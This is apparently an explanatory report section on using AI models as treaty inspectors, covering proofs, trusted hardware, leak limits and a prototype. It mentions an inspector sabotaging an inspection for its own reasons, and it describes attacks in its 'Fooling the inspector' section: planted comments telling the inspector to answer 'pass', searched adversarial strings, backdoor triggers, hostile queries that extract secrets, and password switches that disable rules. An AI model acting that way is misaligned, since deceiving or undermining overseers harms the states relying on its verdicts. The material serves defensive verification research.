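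A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to define the most important properties of AI models mathematically. To prove that a model is honest, someone would have to define honesty as a condition on billions of weights and every possible conversation. If honesty means never asserting what the model believes to be false, the definition must specify which patterns of numbers count as beliefs, and nobody can do that precisely. Not seeking power and doing one's best on a test are hard to define for the same reason.

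Proofs are therefore more useful for the software around a model. Engineers can specify that every message passes through a log, that a program can't write to certain files, or that a switch never exceeds a set rate. These guarantees hold even if the model is dishonest, though they don't limit what it can achieve through permitted messages.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, wants to extend this approach with its Safeguarded AI program. The program aims to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that controls physical systems. In its original design, for example, an AI that plans how to balance a power grid would have to supply a proof with each plan. People would provide a specification of acceptable outcomes and a mathematical model of the grid, including its uncertainties. A checker would then confirm that, according to the model, the risk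 of an unacceptable outcome stays below a stated limit.

Nobody would need to understand or trust the AI that made the plan, but the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid. Engineers know the physics of power lines well and can check their predictions against measurements. They have no comparable equations for how an AI's advice will affect the people who read it.

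## An AI inspector that both sides accept

A machine-checked proof needs a precise specification, but many questions a treaty would raise about AI take judgment, such as whether code disguises a forbidden training run or whether a model gave useful help with a weapon. A foreign expert could answer these questions by reading the code or the transcripts, but would learn the secrets in them. Scher and Thiergart suggest having an AI system examine the secret material instead and report only a harmless result, such as whether a model passed an agreed evaluation. They call this AI-powered zero-knowledge work and judge it feasible in one to four years.

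The name comes from zero-knowledge proofs, but the AI system proves nothing mathematically, and both sides have to trust its judgment. The main example is an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design together to test each other's models. An ordinary program could count the right answers to a fixed list of questions, but the bot would be useful for tests in which the tester adapts along the way, trying new prompts and fine-tuning the model. Such tests require direct access to the weights, which a state is unlikely to give a rival's staff.

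### How an inspection might work

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues describe the general arrangement in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025). In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The two agree on a model and a prompt. The model reads the business's code and database and can answer only YES or NO.

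Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both states have checked. Combining the two ideas gives a possible procedure for a treaty:

1. **Agree on the inspector.** The states choose a model and fix its prompt, the kinds of files it may read and the answers it may give.
2. **Confirm its weights.** Each state computes the hash of its own copy. Both hashes must match the one in the machine's attestation.
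3. **Load the evidence.** The inspected state handed over hashes of its records when it made them. It now sends the records themselves, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment in the neutral data center. Software there checks them against the earlier hashes, so the state can't substitute a cleaned-up version. The other state can add secret test questions.
4. **Run it and restrict the output.** The inspector examines the records. A separate, simple program releases its answer only if the answer is on the agreed list.
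5. **Erase its memory.** The operators delete the records and cut the power, so that nothing carries over to the next inspection.

Today's chips make some of these steps difficult. Shumailov and colleagues note that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 and H200 can't guarantee that a model keeps nothing from one job to the next, so the operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia didn't design this mode to withstand advanced physical attacks.

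An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the company that put the key in the chip. Nvidia and Intel are American, so China would have to believe that no US agency had a copy of their keys. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both trusted. Having each side test a chip in turn doesn't help, because whichever side has it last could alter it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides examine the hardware together.

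In a thought experiment, Shumailov and colleagues replace keys with physical barriers. Engineers would build an open model directly into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, and put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Nobody has built such a device for a large model.

### How much a report can leak

If a report can take N different forms, it can give away at most log₂ N bits of information, even if the inspector is working for the other side.

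| What the inspector may report | Possible reports | Most it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pass, fail or no result | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Pass or fail, at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments | 2,000 | 11 bits |
| A page of free text (700 tokens) | 128,000⁷⁰⁰ | About 11,900 bits |

The last row uses Llama 3.1's vocabulary. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, so in theory the page has room for 46 keys. Prose that still reads naturally would hold far fewer, but one key could be enough.

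Leaks also add up across questions. If the inspecting state could ask anything, it could learn a 256-bit key with 256 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit. The states therefore have to fix the questions and how many times the inspector may answer them. This limits how much information leaks, but not how valuable it is. A single "yes" could tell a rival that a military model can break into the rival's air defenses.

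Restricting the output doesn't make the answer correct, either. A false "pass" takes up one bit, just like a true one.

### Red and green lights

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A detector next to a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but the full radiation measurement would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria (such as the type of plutonium and a minimum mass), and shows only a green or red light.

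The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later designed one together. No treaty has yet relied on one to confirm warheads, so the precedent is limited to engineering and exercises.

The host fears that the device records too much, while the inspectors fear that it reports a pass whatever it inspects. One solution is to build several identical devices, choose one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take another apart at home.

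Both sides can easily have identical copies of an AI model, but they learn much less from taking one apart than they would from an information barrier. The rule inside an information barrier can be short enough for engineers on both sides to read, whereas nobody can read a language model's weights that way.

### Compared with people and proofs

States usually prefer to send their own inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, the states inspect each other. Agreements among many states use a treaty body or an outside organization about half the time. Uppsala University (2026) points out that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A shared AI inspector might have the same advantage, but only if neither state suspected the other of controlling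 it.

| | Human inspector | AI inspector | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable questions | Almost any, including new ones that arise during a visit | Questions of judgment about code, text or records | Questions with an exact definition |
| What the other side learns | Whatever the inspector remembers | The agreed answer, if the hardware is secure | Whether the claim is true |
| Basis for trust | The inspector's training and loyalty | Tests of the model, and the attestation | Mathematical assumptions |
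| Main weakness | Espionage, and too few people | Manipulation and planted loyalties | Cost and a narrow range of uses |

Running a model on hidden data is far slower with cryptography than in a trusted execution environment. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a cryptographic method that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days. A trusted execution environment adds less than 7% to the model's normal running time.

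When a check follows an exact rule, though, a language model may be a worse tool than ordinary code. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether colorings of 1,000 random networks gave connected points different colors. It was right only 35% of the time and recognized 14% of the valid colorings. Newer models would probably do much better, but a few lines of code can do this task without error. The model was better at writing such code than at checking the colorings. This suggests having the inspector write a checking program, which both states could read before running it on the secret data.

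Cryptography and AI inspectors could also share the work of verification. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened. It could prove that a particular test was run, for example, but an expert or an AI inspector would still have to judge whether the test was a good one.

Another advantage of human inspectors is that they can explain an accusation. If an AI inspector reports only "fail", the accuser has nothing to show other governments and the accused has nothing to rebut, so the result would probably have to trigger a second procedure. Scher and Thiergart suggest one for a simpler tool, a classifier that labels each input and output of a state's models "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee would examine the flagged cases on isolated computers.

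They point out that such a classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious breach takes many queries. If it catches only 1% of forbidden queries, and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of 500 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

An inspector that gives a single verdict on a whole program doesn't get so many chances.

### A working prototype

Duddu and He built a working version of the idea in 2026. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion weights in a trusted execution environment on an H100. The machine signed statements about the weights it used, the private inputs it received and the answers it produced.

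In tests, outsiders questioned a model that had access to private documents. The trusted execution environment couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. Without further protection, hostile queries extracted secrets in 49% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the task.

Duddu and He then added two defenses. They trained the models to withhold secrets even when an attacker disturbed their internal activity, and had a second model read each answer and remove any secrets that remained. Together, these defenses cut the leaks to between 0% and 4%. Every reply also took the same number of tokens to produce, so that its length would reveal nothing. The second model's check added 8.6 seconds to answers that had taken two or three seconds, while the signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time.

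The leak rates count only secrets that a standard program had recognized beforehand, mainly names, places and dates. A clever training method has no such recognizable form, so the defenses could easily let it through. Duddu and He also assume the chip manufacturer is honest and exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing.

The experiments tested whether someone could get secrets out of the model, but not how easily an inspected state could change the model's verdict. For a treaty, that is the larger gap, because the state already knows its own secrets and would want to change the verdict.

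### Fooling the inspector

The inspected state supplies the material that the inspector reads, so it can try to include something that manipulates the inspector. A comment in the code might instruct the inspector to answer "pass". A less obvious string of characters, found by trial and error, might have the same effect. Scher and Thiergart say that models will need better resistance to such attacks before this kind of inspection can work.

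Open weights make the problem worse, as Shumailov and colleagues warn, because an attacker can prepare in private. Suppose one random manipulation in a million fools the inspector. A state that gets a single attempt per inspection has almost no chance. But if it can run its own copy, ten million attempts will find a successful manipulation with a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

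The other danger is that one state has trained the inspector to pass that state whenever a certain phrase appears. Auditing agents often miss planted behaviors, even in tests where every model has one. A filter on the inspector's output can't catch a false pass, because "pass" is a permitted answer.

Both dangers favor the stronger AI power. It can use better models to search for manipulations, and it may know of a class of weaknesses that the other state doesn't. The weaker state could insist on an older, simpler inspector that its experts have studied for longer, but an older model may not understand the newest systems well enough to judge them. Scher and Thiergart note the reverse problem, that a model capable enough for some task may not be trustworthy, since it could also sabotage the inspection for its own reasons.

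### What the two sides could do about it

Scher and Thiergart rely on joint training to answer this concern. If engineers from both states watched the whole process, each state could have more confidence that the other had planted nothing in the model. No two rival states appear to have trained a model together. They would have to reveal training methods that companies guard closely, and each would have to search the data the other contributed for a hidden trigger. The British and Norwegian work on information barriers is an encouraging example of joint design, but it involved two allies and a much simpler device.

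Duddu and He used open weights for their prototype. Both states can study an open model for as long as they like, but whoever trained it, probably a company in one of the two countries, knows more about its training data than anyone else.

The states could also use several inspectors, for example one from each side. Suppose each inspector misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest conduct, and their errors are independent.

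| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two inspectors flags | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both inspectors flag | 36% | 0.25% |

If either inspector can raise an alarm, a state gains nothing by making its own inspector secretly loyal to it, because the other side's inspector still works. However, the other side might train its inspector to make false accusations. When the two inspectors disagree, people would have to decide which is right. A manipulation that fools both inspectors would make the 4% in the table far too optimistic.

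To avoid bias in their evaluation, Duddu and He used a model from Alibaba in China to check answers from French and American models. None of the models had a planted loyalty, so the arrangement hasn't been tested against one, which is the test that matters for a treaty.

The inspector could also be drawn at random from a pool of ten models after the inspected state has handed over the hashes of its records. A manipulation that works on only one of the models would then succeed one time in ten. This is untested, and a manipulation might work on several models.

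Domestic regulation would be an easier place to start. Harack and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a neutral facility to show companies that its checks can't expose their data. Companies and regulators could then find many of the practical faults before two rival states depended on the system.

### Three inspections or seven

However good the AI inspector becomes, someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

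Suppose each visit had a 40% chance of exposing a secret test. Three visits would expose it 78% of the time and seven visits 97% of the time. We can calculate how much the four extra visits would help, but not whether 78% is enough. As Daley points out, neither three nor seven came from a seismologist. Both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. More visits also meant more opportunities for spying. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

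An AI inspector could make this choice easier, since one more yes-or-no answer may reveal less than one more visit, but it wouldn't remove the choice. Daley argues that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets the inspecting side infer more from what it sees. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

Harack and colleagues also treat the required level of certainty as a political question and note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They ask how worried a state should be if a flawless system covers 80% of its rival's computing hardware. The answer depends on what the rival could do with the other 20%, and on how much the state would lose if it discovered this too late.

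### Models that refuse to help break a treaty

Scher and Thiergart discuss a related idea, in which states agree to deploy only models that follow international agreements. If AI systems do much of a country's research, a government planning to cheat would need their help, for example to develop training methods that get around a bandwidth limit. A model trained to respect the treaty would refuse. The rule wouldn't make the model more expensive to run, so it might be worth having even if it sometimes failed.

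They estimate that this would take between one and a hundred years, and put a question mark after the hundred. Models that follow such a rule most of the time may arrive fairly soon, but nobody knows how to guarantee that much more capable models will follow it. The government also controls the model, so it could fine-tune the rule away or plant a password that switches it off. Researchers studying how to protect open models from such changes mostly consider attackers with less than 1% of the original training budget. A state might spend more than that entire budget if it could do so secretly.

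Inspectors could check that a model has the rule by repeating parts of its training and confirming that the deployed weights came from that training. Ordinary evaluations wouldn't be enough, because they don't reliably show what a model tends to do. The rule also has to change whenever the treaty does, unlike a ban on helping with biological weapons. Some governments may reject the rule outright because they don't want models that put a treaty ahead of the national interest.

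A sincere model could still help a cheater by mistake. Harack and colleagues observe that a model answering questions about hacking can't distinguish a user who is defending a network from one who is attacking it. Likewise, an engineer who asks how to train a model over slow connections may work for a company trying to save money or for a state trying to evade the inspectors' switches.
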